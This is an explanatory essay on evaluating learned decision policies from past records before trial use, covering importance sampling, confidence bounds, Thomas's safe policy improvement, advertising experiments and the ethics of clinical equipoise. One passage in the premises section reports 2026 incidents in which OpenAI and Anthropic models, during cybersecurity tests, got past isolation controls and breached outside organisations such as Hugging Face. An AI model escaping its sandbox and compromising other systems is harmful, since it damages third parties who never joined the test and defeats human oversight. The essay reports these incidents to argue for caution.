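# The case for evidence before trial use of learned policies in safety-critical fields

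## The argument for evidence before trial use

A learned policy is a rule for choosing actions, derived by a computer from data or a model. Websites use such rules to pick advertisements, and researchers and companies have developed them for treating sepsis, granting loans, dosing insulin, keeping aircraft apart, driving cars and cooling industrial plant. Where a bad rule could kill people, ruin them or break the law, many researchers hold that whoever proposes the rule should estimate its performance from records of past decisions before running it and averaging the results.

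The methods for evaluating a learned policy before trial use come mostly from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards how to make sequences of decisions. The ethical argument is older and comes mostly from medicine, because doctors have long had to decide when they may give a patient an unproven treatment.

### A treatment rule and its proposed replacement

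Suppose a hospital doctor checks the temperature, oxygen level and blood tests of a patient with a severe lung infection each morning, then decides whether to give a certain drug. The doctor is following a policy, which is a rule that gives the action to take, or the probability of each action, in each situation. The rule need not be written down. It can involve probabilities because doctors vary, and of two patients with the same readings, one may get the drug and the other may not. The policy in use, whose decisions produced the hospital's records, is the current policy, which papers call the behavior policy. If a computer program analyses those records and proposes a different rule, that rule is the candidate policy, which papers call the evaluation policy or target policy.

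A trajectory is the record of one patient from admission to discharge or death, listing the situations, actions and rewards in order. A reward is a number that scores how things are going. The simplest choice here is to give no reward until day thirty, then 1 if the patient is alive and 0 if not. The return is the total reward of one trajectory, so each patient's return is 1 or 0. A policy's performance is its average return, which here is the thirty-day survival rate. If 10% of patients die under the doctors' policy, its performance is 0.90.

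Off-policy evaluation means estimating the candidate's performance from trajectories that another policy produced. In *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang and Li (2015) sort the methods into two rough classes. An analyst can fit a model of how patients respond to the drug and run the candidate inside it, but the model may be wrong by an amount that the data do not reveal. Or the analyst can use the real trajectories and give more weight to those in which the doctor happened to act as the candidate would have. That estimate is right on average, but it becomes erratic as the number of decisions grows. If treatment lasts ten mornings and the doctor has an even chance of agreeing with the candidate on each of them, about one trajectory in 1,024 follows the candidate throughout. A hospital with 5,000 past patients would have about five such trajectories.

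Jiang and Li also insist that the program's rule must not depend on the trajectories used to evaluate it. A program that searches thousands of rules will choose one partly because it happened to do well on the records it searched, so the estimate must come from the records of patients the program has not seen.

Even then the estimate can fail. One requirement is support, which means the records must contain every action the candidate might take, in the situations where it would take it. If doctors never gave the drug to patients with kidney failure, the records can't show how such patients fare on it. A fitted model will still produce a number for them, but only by extrapolation. Li, Munos and Szepesvári (2015), in *Toward Minimax Off-policy Value Estimation*, call the task "clearly infeasible" when the current policy gives some action zero probability. Rare actions are nearly as bad. If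 doctors choose a very high dose for one patient in a thousand, a file of 2,000 patients still has a 13.5% chance of containing no case of it, and then no method can recover the dose's effect from that file.

The other requirement is the absence of confounding, the distortion that arises when something missing from the records influenced both the action and the outcome. Suppose doctors tend to give the drug to patients who look very ill, but nobody records how ill the patients look. Invented numbers show how large the distortion can be.

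| | Doctors gave the drug | Doctors withheld it |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who looked very ill | 140 of 700 died (20%) | 50 of 200 died (25%) |
| Other patients | 9 of 300 died (3%) | 32 of 800 died (4%) |
| All patients | 149 of 1,000 died (14.9%) | 82 of 1,000 died (8.2%) |

The drug helps in both groups, but the analyst sees only the bottom row, in which patients on the drug die almost twice as often. A program working from that row would never give the drug, and would predict that mortality falls from the present 11.6% to 8.2%. Mortality would actually rise to about 13.5%. More records of the same kind would only make the analyst more confident in the wrong figure.

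Records can also become outdated. In the doctoral dissertation *Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Thomas (2015) gives the example of bacteria that become resistant to a treatment after the hospital has collected its data. An estimate from the old data would then overstate the treatment's effectiveness. Thomas accepts this as a limit of the method, because past data can guide a decision only if the future resembles the past in some respect.

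### The premises

According to Jiang and Li, off-policy evaluation matters whenever running the policy would be "expensive, risky, or unethical/illegal". Li and colleagues point out that a helicopter may crash under a new policy, a new way of choosing advertisements may drive users off a website, and law or ethics may rule out testing a treatment on patients. Both papers cover this in a few sentences and then turn to statistics.

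1. Trial use of a candidate policy exposes real people, vehicles or plant to its decisions, even in a study and even under supervision.
2. In some fields a bad decision does harm that nobody can undo, or breaks the law.
3. The current policy has left records of what it did and what followed.
4. From those records an analyst can estimate how the candidate would perform, without letting it decide anything.
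5. So the people who propose the candidate should make that estimate first, and trial use should wait for it.

Premise 1 needs stating because people do speak of "only a test". Events at AI companies in 2026 show how a test can affect people who never joined it. OpenAI acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that in July, during internal cybersecurity evaluations, its models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report of August 26 showed that it had missed several earlier warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Anthropic, a rival developer, had disclosed on July 30 that its own models breached three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. OpenAI went on to treat training itself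 as a source of exposure and paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened safeguards, as eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported. Older safety-critical industries use a standard document, the safety case, to decide whether a system may go ahead. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

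Premise 2 holds much more strongly in some of the examples that Li and colleagues list than in others. A website can weigh the losses from a bad week against the value of what it learns. A hospital cannot weigh a patient's death in the same way, and where the law forbids a trial, the trial is ruled out whatever its value. Unfortunately, the records are often best where the stakes are lowest. A website can choose advertisements partly at random and log the probabilities, which removes most of the trouble with support and confounding, whereas doctors choose treatments for reasons they do not fully record.

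The argument therefore depends mostly on premise 4, which is true only under the conditions above. Privacy concerns aside, hardly anyone would object to looking at the records first, since this takes little effort and exposes nobody to a new treatment. People disagree about the second half of the conclusion, "wait for the estimate", because it leaves open what the estimate has to show.

### Three standards of proof

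Thomas sets a strict standard, introducing it with the example of a doctor's policy for treating a disease that is sometimes fatal. Under this standard, a new policy is safe to deploy if and only if there is high confidence that it is at least as good as the current one. A few lines later, Thomas words the standard differently, calling a method safe if, with high confidence, every change it makes to the policy is an improvement.

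Formally, the user chooses a baseline level of performance and a tolerated probability of error, say 5%. An algorithm is safe if it has less than a 5% chance of returning a policy that performs below the baseline. When there is too little data, it may return "No Solution Found", and the doctors carry on as before. To check a policy, the algorithm computes a lower confidence bound, a value with at most a 5% chance of exceeding the policy's true performance, and compares it with the baseline.

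The conclusion then depends on where the user sets the baseline, and people confuse three standards here. Suppose the survival rate under the doctors is 90%, and the candidate's survival rate estimated from the records is 91%, with a lower confidence bound of 89.2%.

| Standard | What the records must show | Verdict in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Proven better | The lower bound lies above 90% | Fails |
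| Proven no worse | The lower bound lies above 90% minus a margin fixed beforehand, here one point | Passes |
| Promising enough for a trial | The estimate is at least 90%, and the lower bound excludes a harm too large to risk in a trial, here survival below 85% | Passes |

With a margin of zero, "better" and "no worse" require practically the same evidence, so Thomas can switch between the two phrases without affecting the algorithm. With a larger margin, they require different evidence. A margin of one point means that somebody has agreed to tolerate up to ten more deaths per thousand patients, presumably in return for something else, such as a cheaper drug or fewer side effects. The 85% in the last row is also a choice about risk and can't be derived from statistics.

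Thomas's definition is also a weaker guarantee than it appears. A program that returns "No Solution Found" 96% of the time and a bad policy the other 4% meets the definition at 5%, even though every policy it returns is bad. The guarantee applies to the procedure as a whole, so it doesn't justify 95% confidence that a particular returned policy is good. Thomas points this out and adds a second aim, that the algorithm should return good policies often. In one of the dissertation's experiments, on a standard toy problem about driving an underpowered car up a hill, the algorithms returned a policy every time once they had 5,000 trajectories.

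The definition also concerns averages. A treatment rule that saves more patients overall but kills more of the very old would pass, unless someone had designed the reward to account for very old patients. Thomas mentions a related problem, that an "improved" policy may behave worse because the formal definition of "good" was poor, but does not claim to have solved it.

### What a trial costs

Suppose the hospital skips the records and goes straight to a randomised trial, in which chance assigns each patient either to the doctors' policy or to the candidate. Suppose also that the candidate is in truth slightly worse, and that mortality under it is 12% instead of 10%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with the usual two-sided 5% test, the trial needs

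n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.12 × 0.88) / 0.02² ≈ 3,840

patients in each arm. Among the 3,840 on the candidate policy, about 461 will die, against 384 under the doctors. The answer costs about 77 extra deaths, and one such trial in five will still miss the harm.

Detecting a smaller harm takes more patients and leads to more deaths. Halving the gap in mortality roughly quadruples the number of patients needed, so if the candidate raises mortality only to 11%, each arm needs about 14,750 patients and the trial causes about 147 extra deaths.

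A trial of this size would usually have a monitoring committee, which sees the interim results and can recommend stopping. If the committee for a trial of the 12% policy looks once, when half the patients have finished, the policy will already have caused about 38 extra deaths. If the committee stops only for a difference of 2.8 standard errors, the threshold in a common design by the statisticians O'Brien and Fleming, it will stop about one such trial in five, and the average number of extra deaths will fall only from 77 to about 69. With a lower threshold for signs of harm, say 1.645 standard errors, it will stop nearly two in three, and the average will fall to about 53. But it will then also stop one in twenty trials of a policy that is exactly as good as the doctors'. Stopping early also exaggerates the difference, because meeting the stricter threshold at the halfway point requires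 an observed gap of at least 2.8 percentage points, when the true gap is 2.

Early stopping reduces the harm to patients in a trial but doesn't eliminate it, which is the practical reason to study past records first. An analyst needs thousands of past patients to detect a two-point difference, and often many more than a trial would need, because doctors treated only some of them as the candidate policy would have. But reading these patients' files does them no harm, since they have already been treated.

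The same arithmetic is also a reason not to wait too long. If the candidate actually lowers mortality to 8%, a trial needs about 3,210 patients per arm, and about 64 people in the doctors' arm die who would have lived under the candidate. While a hospital waits for perfect records, avoidable deaths continue at the same rate.

### The objection from equipoise

A rule that demands proof before any trial seems self-defeating, because no trial could go ahead under it. If the records already prove the candidate better, a randomised trial would withhold the better treatment from half its patients. If they do not, the rule forbids the trial that would settle the matter.

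Medicine faced a version of this problem long before anyone proposed letting a computer choose a drug. Ethicists held that a doctor may enrol patients in a trial only in a state of equipoise, meaning genuine uncertainty about which treatment is better. Freedman (1987), in *Equipoise and the Ethics of Clinical Research*, argued that most writers had misunderstood this requirement to mean that the evidence for the two treatments must be exactly even. He called this theoretical equipoise and described it as "balanced on a knife's edge". Any hunch upsets it, and so does the result from the first pair of patients, which contributes as much to the final result as that from the last pair. Freedman thought monitoring committees did not solve the problem, because a doctor who agrees not to look at results that bear on a patient's treatment is already failing the patient.

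Freedman's alternative, clinical equipoise, depends on uncertainty within the profession rather than in the individual doctor. It exists when expert clinicians disagree, or are about to disagree, over which treatment is preferable, and each side grants that the other has evidence. A trial is then ethical if its design makes it reasonable to expect that a successful result will end the disagreement. The investigators may privately favour the new treatment, and even want it for their own families, as long as they recognise that competent colleagues disagree. They should stop the trial once they or the committee believe that no open-minded clinician who knew the results would still favour the other side.

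This weakens the second half of the dilemma. Suppose the records put the candidate one point ahead of the doctors, but some clinicians suspect that the doctors were reacting to something missing from the records. This is an honest disagreement that a trial could settle, so the hospital may run one. If the records convinced every informed clinician, the hospital could adopt the candidate without a trial and monitor the results. Ordinary treatment records will seldom be that convincing, because the suspicion of confounding is so hard to dispel. For medicine, Premise 5 is therefore about right if it requires promising evidence before a trial, but too strong if it requires proof.

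Clinical equipoise still requires some evidence before a trial. In Freedman's standard case for testing a new treatment B, "some evidence suggests that B will be superior". If three engineers believe in a program but no clinician has examined it, the profession is not yet divided over it, and evidence from records is an obvious way to start that debate. Equipoise also rules out a trial once the evidence has settled the question. Fergusson and colleagues reviewed 64 trials of aprotinin, a drug that reduces bleeding in surgery, and found that the estimate of its effect had settled after the first twelve, so by Freedman's test there was no doubt left for the other 52 to resolve.

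Thirty years after Freedman proposed clinical equipoise, London and Weijer still defended it as an explanation of how a doctor can leave a patient's treatment to chance. Critics object that it applies a treating doctor's duties to research, where the researcher and participant have a different relationship. This criticism has some force for learned policies, since the person who runs the trial may be an engineer with no patients. But the absence of a doctor's duties does not justify the engineer in exposing people to a policy without evidence, and the main international code of research ethics applies to doctors and other researchers alike.

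That code is the World Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki* (2024), the latest revision of principles it first adopted in 1964. Before research on people begins, the Declaration requires thorough knowledge of the scientific literature and adequate laboratory work, with animal experiments where appropriate. Researchers must weigh the predictable risks and burdens against the foreseeable benefits, and may go ahead only if they are confident that they can manage those risks. An independent ethics committee must approve the protocol first. If the risks turn out to outweigh the benefits, or the results become conclusive, the researchers must decide whether to change the study or stop it at once. The Declaration does not require proof that the new treatment is better, but a hospital that had good records and ignored them would have trouble showing that it had assessed the predictable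 risks.

The best reply to the dilemma builds on this by replacing the single threshold with a separate level of evidence for each step of exposure. The hospital can begin by running the program silently, with nobody seeing its recommendations. This exposes no patients, so it needs hardly any evidence beforehand. It shows how often the program would disagree with the doctors, but not what would happen if they followed its advice. Next, the doctors might see the advice and remain free to reject it, which requires an estimate from the records and a check that the records contain the actions in question. A small monitored trial needs to meet the "promising" standard, and general use needs to meet one of the two stricter standards.

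The early steps are safe because they are small, but small steps also provide little evidence. In a first hundred patients, about ten would die under the doctors' policy, give or take three. If a candidate policy led to thirty deaths, the difference would be clear long before the hundredth patient, but twelve deaths would look ordinary. The first hundred patients can therefore reveal a disastrous policy but cannot show that a policy is as good as the doctors', so whoever approves the next step still has to rely on the records or a model for that evidence. The scheme also assumes that a step can be small. A hospital can limit a first trial to a hundred patients, but nobody can limit the harm from a collision between two airliners in the same way.

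## An advertising policy judged from logged visits

Web advertising is the least dangerous of the cases, since a company with a bad policy loses only some clicks. It also has the best records, because the choices are randomised and logged. This makes advertising a good place to find out how much past data can prove when they have few flaws.

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, showed how to compute a lower confidence bound for a policy that nobody has used. All three were affiliated with Adobe, whose software picks advertisements for other companies' websites.

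### Reweighting the log

How likely a policy is to produce a given trajectory depends partly on the policy and partly on the world. The policy supplies the probability of each action. The world supplies the probability of the first situation, of each reward and of each new situation. If we divide a trajectory's probability under the candidate by its probability under the current policy, everything that belongs to the world cancels, because it is the same in both. What remains is the importance weight:

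w = (candidate's probability of action 1 / current policy's probability of action 1) × … × (the same ratio for the last action)

The importance-weighted return is w times the trajectory's return R. Its average over trajectories from the current policy equals the candidate's performance, since

Σ p_current × (p_candidate / p_current) × R = Σ p_candidate × R,

where the sum runs over all possible trajectories. The analyst never needs a model of how visitors behave, only the two policies' probabilities for the actions in the log. Statisticians call this importance sampling.

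Suppose a website has two advertisements, A and B, and shows each visitor one of them, once. The current policy shows A to 80% of visitors and B to 20%, and the candidate policy would swap the two shares. The site has logged 1,000 visits.

| | Visits | Clicks | Weight | Weighted clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saw A | 800 | 8 | 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25 | 2 |
| Saw B | 200 | 4 | 0.80 / 0.20 = 4 | 16 |
| All | 1,000 | 12 | | 18 |

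The estimate for the candidate is 18/1,000 = 0.018 clicks per visit, 50% higher than the current policy's 0.012. But 16 of the 18 weighted clicks come from four people. If B were no better than A and 1% of its viewers clicked on average, there would still be about a one in seven chance of four or more clicks from its 200 viewers.

The weighted clicks have a standard deviation of about 0.253 per visit, so the estimate has a standard error of 0.008, and the normal approximation gives a 95% lower bound of 0.018 − 1.645 × 0.008 ≈ 0.005. On this evidence, the candidate could be less than half as good as the current policy. If the click rates stayed the same, the site would need about 4,800 logged visits to raise the bound above 0.012. It would need only about 1,300 visits if it ran the candidate, so evaluating the candidate from logs takes nearly four times as much data.

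### Twenty decisions per visitor

The advertisement a visitor is most likely to click today may not be the one that leads to the most clicks over all their visits. Thomas and colleagues therefore treated each visitor's visits as a sequence of 20 decisions, which made the importance weight a product of 20 ratios.

Suppose the two policies keep to their 80/20 and 20/80 shares on every visit. A visitor who sees B all 20 times gets a weight of 4²⁰, about 1.1 trillion. A typical visitor sees A 16 times and B four times, and gets a weight of 0.00000006. In theory the weights average exactly 1, but most of that average comes from visitors who are almost certainly not in the log. Under the candidate policy, 63% of visitors would see B at least 16 times, compared with one in 72 million under the current policy. An analyst with a million trajectories will therefore usually get an estimate close to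 zero and, very rarely, an enormous one.

The severity of this problem depends heavily on how far the candidate departs from the current policy. In this example, the average squared weight is 3.25 for one decision and about 17 billion (3.25²⁰) for 20. If the candidate moved the shares only from 80/20 to 70/30, the average squared weight would be 1.0625 for one decision and about 3.4 for 20. With a realistic amount of data, importance weighting can therefore evaluate a modest revision of a policy but not a radical one.

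### Cutting off the upper tail

A lower confidence bound subtracts an allowance for bad luck from the sample average. The normal approximation that gave 0.005 above is only an approximation, and it is least trustworthy when a few huge values dominate the average. Thomas and colleagues wanted a bound that holds for any distribution of returns, so they began with inequalities that assume only that the values are independent and lie between 0 and some maximum b. (They rescale returns to lie between 0 and 1, but a weighted return can be much larger than 1.)

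The best known is Hoeffding's inequality. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true average μ satisfies

μ ≥ sample average − b √(ln(1/δ) / 2n),

where n is the number of trajectories. Maurer and Pontil's empirical Bernstein inequality also uses the sample variance V:

μ ≥ sample average − √(2V ln(2/δ) / n) − 7b ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)).

Here b is divided by n instead of √n, so its effect shrinks faster as n grows. Both inequalities still need many visits to give a useful bound. In the example with one decision, b is only 4, yet 1,000 visits give a Hoeffding bound of −0.137 and a Bernstein bound of −0.038. Neither is informative, since a click rate can't be negative. The Bernstein bound would need about 23,000 visits to exceed 0.012, compared with 4,800 for the normal approximation.

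With 20 decisions, b becomes absurdly large. Thomas and colleagues tried the inequalities on the toy problem of the underpowered car, using 100,000 trajectories of 20 steps. They put b, the largest possible weighted return, at about 10^9.4, or 2.5 billion. The largest weighted return that occurred was about 316, and the average was 0.191. Both inequalities widen the margin of error to allow for values in the billions, even though none appeared.

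Their repair relies on the fact that a lower bound can do without the upper tail. Choose a threshold c and replace every weighted return above c with c itself. This can only reduce the true average, so any lower bound on the reduced average is also a lower bound on the original one. And the reduced values can't exceed c, so c takes the place of b. Write Y for the smaller of X and c, where X is a weighted return. With a single threshold for all trajectories, their theorem states that with probability at least 1 − δ,

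μ ≥ average of Y − √(2V_Y ln(2/δ) / n) − 7c ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)),

where V_Y is the sample variance of the Y values. The full theorem allows a different threshold for each trajectory, which helps when several past policies produced the log. To prove it, Thomas and colleagues divide each Y by its threshold, so that all the values lie between 0 and 1, apply the empirical Bernstein inequality and then undo the division.

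A high threshold makes the last term large, while a low one discards returns that support the candidate. For the car problem, the best threshold was about 100, which makes the last term less than 0.01. With the full range, that term is about 130,000.

The theorem requires the threshold to be fixed without reference to the data that go into the bound. An analyst who tried many thresholds on the whole log and kept the one with the highest bound would be selecting for lucky errors. Thomas and colleagues therefore set aside one twentieth of the trajectories. They use this sample's average and variance to predict the bound that each threshold would give on the other nineteen twentieths, choose the threshold with the highest prediction, and compute the bound once on the remaining data. They describe the scheme as ad hoc. In the corresponding chapter of the dissertation, Thomas sets aside a fifth,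 reasoning that this wastes at most 20% of the data.

Bottou and colleagues had published a similar idea two years earlier, which Thomas learned of only in 2015. They set any weight above the fifth largest to zero. Since that threshold comes from the same data as the bound, their guarantee is only approximate.

These are the 95% lower bounds for the car problem:

| Method | What it uses | Lower bound |
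|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | average and largest possible value | −5,831,000 |
| Empirical Bernstein | average, variance and largest possible value | −129,703 |
| Anderson | every observed value, in order | 0.055 |
| Thomas and colleagues | average and variance after the cut | 0.154 |

Anderson's 1969 inequality avoids the problem of range because it depends on the largest value observed, not the largest possible. But its bound is looser when the distribution has a short tail, and it applies only if a single policy produced the whole log.

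Working backwards from either of the first two rows gives a largest possible value of about 1.5 billion, while the text of the paper gives 2.5 billion. The discrepancy hardly matters, since both inequalities would be useless with either figure.

### The test on a simulated website

For the advertising test, Adobe supplied data from the website of a Fortune 50 company with hundreds of thousands of visitors a day. Thomas and colleagues used these data to fit a simulator. It represents each visitor by 31 numbers, which change after every visit, and the policy chooses between two broad classes of advertisement. A click gives a reward of 1. Only about 0.38% of visits lead to a click, so most trajectories contain none.

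The current policy averaged about 0.0765 clicks per visitor over the 20 visits. An in-house learning program proposed a candidate whose true average was about 0.086, or 12% higher. Thomas and colleagues knew both figures because they ran each policy for a million simulated visitors. They had to compute the bound without using either figure, from the current policy's trajectories alone.

With 2 million trajectories, the 95% lower bound was 0.077, above 0.0765, so the candidate passed. But the guaranteed gain was under 1%, and Thomas and colleagues noted that this might not justify the cost of changing policies. They generated 3 million more trajectories from the current policy, which raised the bound to 0.0803, a guaranteed gain of 5%. They then ran the candidate in the simulator for another million trajectories and added them to the log. The paper gives a bound of "0.81" for all 6 million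 trajectories, which must be a misprint for 0.081, because 0.81 is more than nine times the candidate's true performance. The bound from Hoeffding's inequality was never above −22.

Thomas and colleagues call their plot of the bounds at every confidence level "an exceptionally compelling argument for deployment". The plot demonstrates the statistics well. The candidate was better, the older inequalities took far longer to show it or never did, and the new bound stayed below the true value. But both the candidate and the current policy that produced the log ran only in a simulator built from data on the company's real visitors. In a simulator, the logged probabilities are certain to be correct and visitors' habits don't change between the log and the launch, so the test could not show how well the method works when either condition fails.

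Uncertainty in the current policy's own figure further weakens the argument for deployment. Thomas and colleagues treated that figure as exact, but estimating it from a million simulated visitors leaves a standard error of roughly 0.0003, and the first bound beat it by only 0.0005.

They also computed a bound three times as the log grew. Each bound has up to a 5% chance of being too high, so the chance that at least one of the three is too high could be as much as 15%. An analyst who plans to compute three bounds can keep this overall chance to at most 5% by allowing each bound a third of that, but doing so requires about 30% more data.

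Two million trajectories are also harder to collect than the site's traffic suggests. Thomas and colleagues compare that number with several hundred thousand visitors a day, but each trajectory consists of 20 visits by one person. Thomas's dissertation repeats the experiment for a Fortune 20 company with only ten visits per person, because few people returned to that site more often. The site's operator also can't know when a trajectory has ended, since a visitor may come back after a year.

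The second experiment needed much less data. With 100,000 trajectories, the bound on the candidate's click rate was 0.447%, against 0.432% for the current policy. The trajectories were half as long, and Thomas used a form of weighting that needs less data because it multiplies each click only by the ratios up to that visit. A tenth of the log came from a policy that chose between the two classes at random. According to Thomas, advertisers commonly treat a small share of users this way to make later analysis easier. When Thomas submitted the dissertation in September 2015, the method had gained some acceptance among its inventors' colleagues at Adobe, who were using these plots to evaluate new policies and working to pass the method on to a product team.

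### Choosing one policy and testing it once

So far, the candidate policy has come from outside the method. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) use a computer to search for the candidate, so they must test it on records that the search has not used.

Suppose a program tests two policies on the same log, and both are worse than the current one. Each has up to a 5% chance of passing by luck, so the chance that the program wrongly passes at least one can be as high as 10%. With 20 such policies and independent errors, that chance can reach 64%. Statisticians call this the multiple comparisons problem.

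The algorithm avoids it by splitting the log:

1. Put one fifth of the trajectories in a training set and four fifths in a test set.
2. Search the training set for the policy with the best predicted performance among those likely to pass the test. If none seems likely to pass, take the one with the highest predicted bound.
3. Compute that policy's lower bound on the test set. If the bound reaches the baseline, return the policy. Otherwise return "no solution found".

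Only one policy is tested on the test set, so the chance of returning a bad one stays at or below 5% however the program searched for it. The analyst could instead test many policies and divide the 5% among them. The amount of data needed would grow only with the logarithm of the number of policies. By the formula above, 20 policies would take about 1.8 times as much data and 1,000 policies about 2.9 times. But splitting the log uses up a fifth of it however many policies there are, and it still works when the program searches a continuous range with too many policies to count.

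The search then has little data, so the program tends to find a policy that performs very well on the training set but fails the test. The algorithm can counter this by restricting the search to blends of the current policy and a new one. If the current policy shows an advertisement 40% of the time, an equal blend will show it between 20% and 70% of the time. The program chooses the proportions by cross-validation, repeatedly training on part of the training set and checking the result on the rest. On the car problem, blending cut the number of trajectories needed for a guaranteed improvement from 900 to 400.

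Thomas and colleagues also tried two bounds that need less data. One is Student's t-test, which assumes that the average of the weighted returns follows a normal distribution. The other is the bootstrap, which draws 2,000 new samples with replacement from the log and uses the spread of their averages to estimate uncertainty. On the car problem, the bootstrap version found improvements with as few as 50 trajectories.

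They call these versions "semi-safe" because each would be safe if a false but reasonable assumption were true. The normal distribution is a good approximation only when there are enough trajectories, and heavy-tailed weights can require a great many. The bootstrap can't draw a value that the log doesn't contain, so it can't account for a rare, enormous weight that hasn't yet occurred. In either case, the true error rate may exceed the 5% the user asked for.

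The errors were modest in tests. Thomas and colleagues drew samples from a distribution with a heavy upper tail and computed each bound 100,000 times. Their exact bound was never too high. The t-test bound was too high less than 5% of the time, approaching 5% as the samples grew, and the bootstrap bound was too high near 5% of the time at all sample sizes. When they ran the whole procedure repeatedly on the car problem, every version accepted a bad policy less than 0.6% of the time. They also note that medical researchers routinely use the bootstrap.

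That is a fair defence for a website, but a hospital might reply that medical researchers usually apply the bootstrap to patients who actually received the treatment, not to a few patients with enormous weights. In the dissertation, Thomas also combines the bootstrap with weighted importance sampling, which divides the total of the weighted returns by the total of the weights. With one trajectory the weight cancels out, and the estimate is just the return that the current policy obtained. In one small simulated world, where the candidate was worse than the current policy, the resulting bounds were too high far more than 5% of the time when there were few trajectories. Thomas answers that such a bound still tends to lie below the current policy's performance, so it rarely leads anyone to adopt the worse policy. This holds if the test is whether the candidate is better than the current policy,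 but the bound would mislead an analyst who needs to know how bad the candidate could be.

A company can also run the algorithm repeatedly, adopting each policy that passes and using it to collect new data. The 5% limit then applies to each round, so over ten rounds the chance of accepting at least one bad policy could reach 50%. (The paper gives the limit for k rounds as 2δ, presumably a slip for kδ.) Thomas and colleagues recommend a version that also reuses old test data in later rounds, after those data have influenced which policies the program proposes. Strictly, its guarantee therefore holds only until the first change of policy. They judged this risk small compared with the benefit of a larger test set, and saw no sign of harm in their experiments.

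### Missing actions and changing visitors

The support condition fails when the candidate policy would show an advertisement that the current policy never shows. Thomas and colleagues prove that the estimate is then too low on average. Trajectories that include that advertisement never appear in the log, and because returns can't be negative, leaving them out can only lower the estimate.

Suppose the candidate would show A to 10% of visitors, B to 40% and a new advertisement C to the other 50%. With click rates of 1% for A and 2% for B, the log supports an estimate of 0.1 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.009, whatever C's click rate is. If 5% of C's viewers click, the candidate's true performance is 0.034, nearly three times that of the current policy. The bound remains valid, but the test will still reject the candidate however many visits the site logs, and it may never approve anything new.

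This protection is easy to lose. Weighted importance sampling would divide 0.009 by the average weight, which is 0.5 here, giving an estimate of 0.018. The candidate would then look better than the current policy even if nobody ever clicked on C. With medical records, the protection would also be lost if the return counted deaths instead of survivals. A treatment missing from the records would contribute no deaths, so the least tested treatment would look the safest. An analyst who wants to limit a harm therefore has to score each patient who avoids it.

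Changes in visitors' behavior are harder to guard against. The guarantee assumes stationarity, meaning that visitors will respond after the launch as they did while the site was collecting the log. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees are only approximate when this assumption is false, and mention that companies often retrain their advertising policies every day because visitors change. Daily retraining is hard to reconcile with a test that needs millions of trajectories. If a site has 300,000 new visitors a day, 5 million of them take about 17 days to arrive, not counting the time for return visits. By then the early part of the log may be out of date, for example because it was recorded during a sale that has ended.

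The site can reduce the problem by comparing the two policies over the same weeks, since a slow season usually lowers both click rates. A fixed baseline such as 0.0765 doesn't adjust for that. But no calculation can rule out a change that affects only the candidate, such as visitors growing tired of an advertisement they used to see rarely.

### Getting more from the same records

Researchers have tried to reduce the amount of data needed by adding a model. Jiang and Li's doubly robust estimator predicts the reward for each action and then uses importance weights only to correct the prediction's mistakes. For a single decision, the estimate is the average over the log of

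(reward that the model predicts under the candidate) + w × (actual reward − predicted reward).

Suppose the model in the example with 1,000 visits is right about A but predicts a click rate of 5% for B instead of 2%. The first part of the estimate is then 0.2 × 0.01 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.042. In the second part, the 200 visits to B produced four clicks where the model predicted ten, so the correction is 4 × (4 − 10) / 1,000 = −0.024. The total is 0.018, as before. The estimate is called "doubly robust" because it is right on average if either the model or the logged probabilities are right.

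A good model doesn't always help much, though. If the model predicted both click rates perfectly, the standard error in this example would fall only from 0.0080 to 0.0079. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from whether particular viewers of B clicked, and no model of average click rates can remove that. The gain is large when the reward is predictable. If every visitor clicked and the model predicted this, the doubly robust estimate would have no error, while plain importance weighting would still have a standard error of about 0.047 with 1,000 visits because the number who saw B varies by chance.

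Thomas and Brunskill (2016), in *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, extended the doubly robust estimator by accepting a small bias in return for lower variance. They also blended the result with a purely model-based estimate, choosing the proportion they predicted would minimize the error. In their simulations, the blend often reduced the mean squared error by orders of magnitude. A small bias of unknown size is acceptable for their purpose, which was an accurate estimate, but a guaranteed lower bound requires a limit on that bias.

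A better estimator also cannot stop error from growing with the number of decisions. Jiang and Li proved a lower limit on the variance of any unbiased estimator in the hardest case, where every different history leads to a different situation, so nothing learned from one history carries over to another. The limit is a sum with one term for each step, and each term multiplies the squared weight accumulated so far by the randomness that remains at that step. Because squared weights can multiply at every decision, the limit can grow exponentially. The doubly robust estimator reaches it when its model is perfect. To do better, an analyst has to assume that different histories lead to the same situations, for instance that only a visitor's last few visits matter, and the strength of the evidence then depends on how well that assumption holds.

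Another approach is to restrict the candidate before testing it. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, count how often the log contains each action in each situation. Where the count falls below a chosen number, the new policy must copy the current policy's probability for that action. Elsewhere the program is free to improve. A website would go on showing C as rarely as it does now until it had seen enough of C, but could change the shares of A and B at once. (Despite the name, this has nothing to do with the bootstrap that resamples a log.)

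This method doesn't multiply weights over a whole trajectory, and it can use well-recorded situations even when others are hardly recorded. But it assumes that the log describes each situation fully, and the original version needs the situations to be few enough to list. Its guarantee also allows the new policy to be somewhat worse than the old one. That allowance shrinks only with the square root of the required count, so halving it takes four times as many examples of every action that the program may change. Scholl and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*, tested such guarantees on benchmark problems and found that they became useful only with huge amounts of data. They also showed that some softer variants, which their inventors had described as provably safe, were not.

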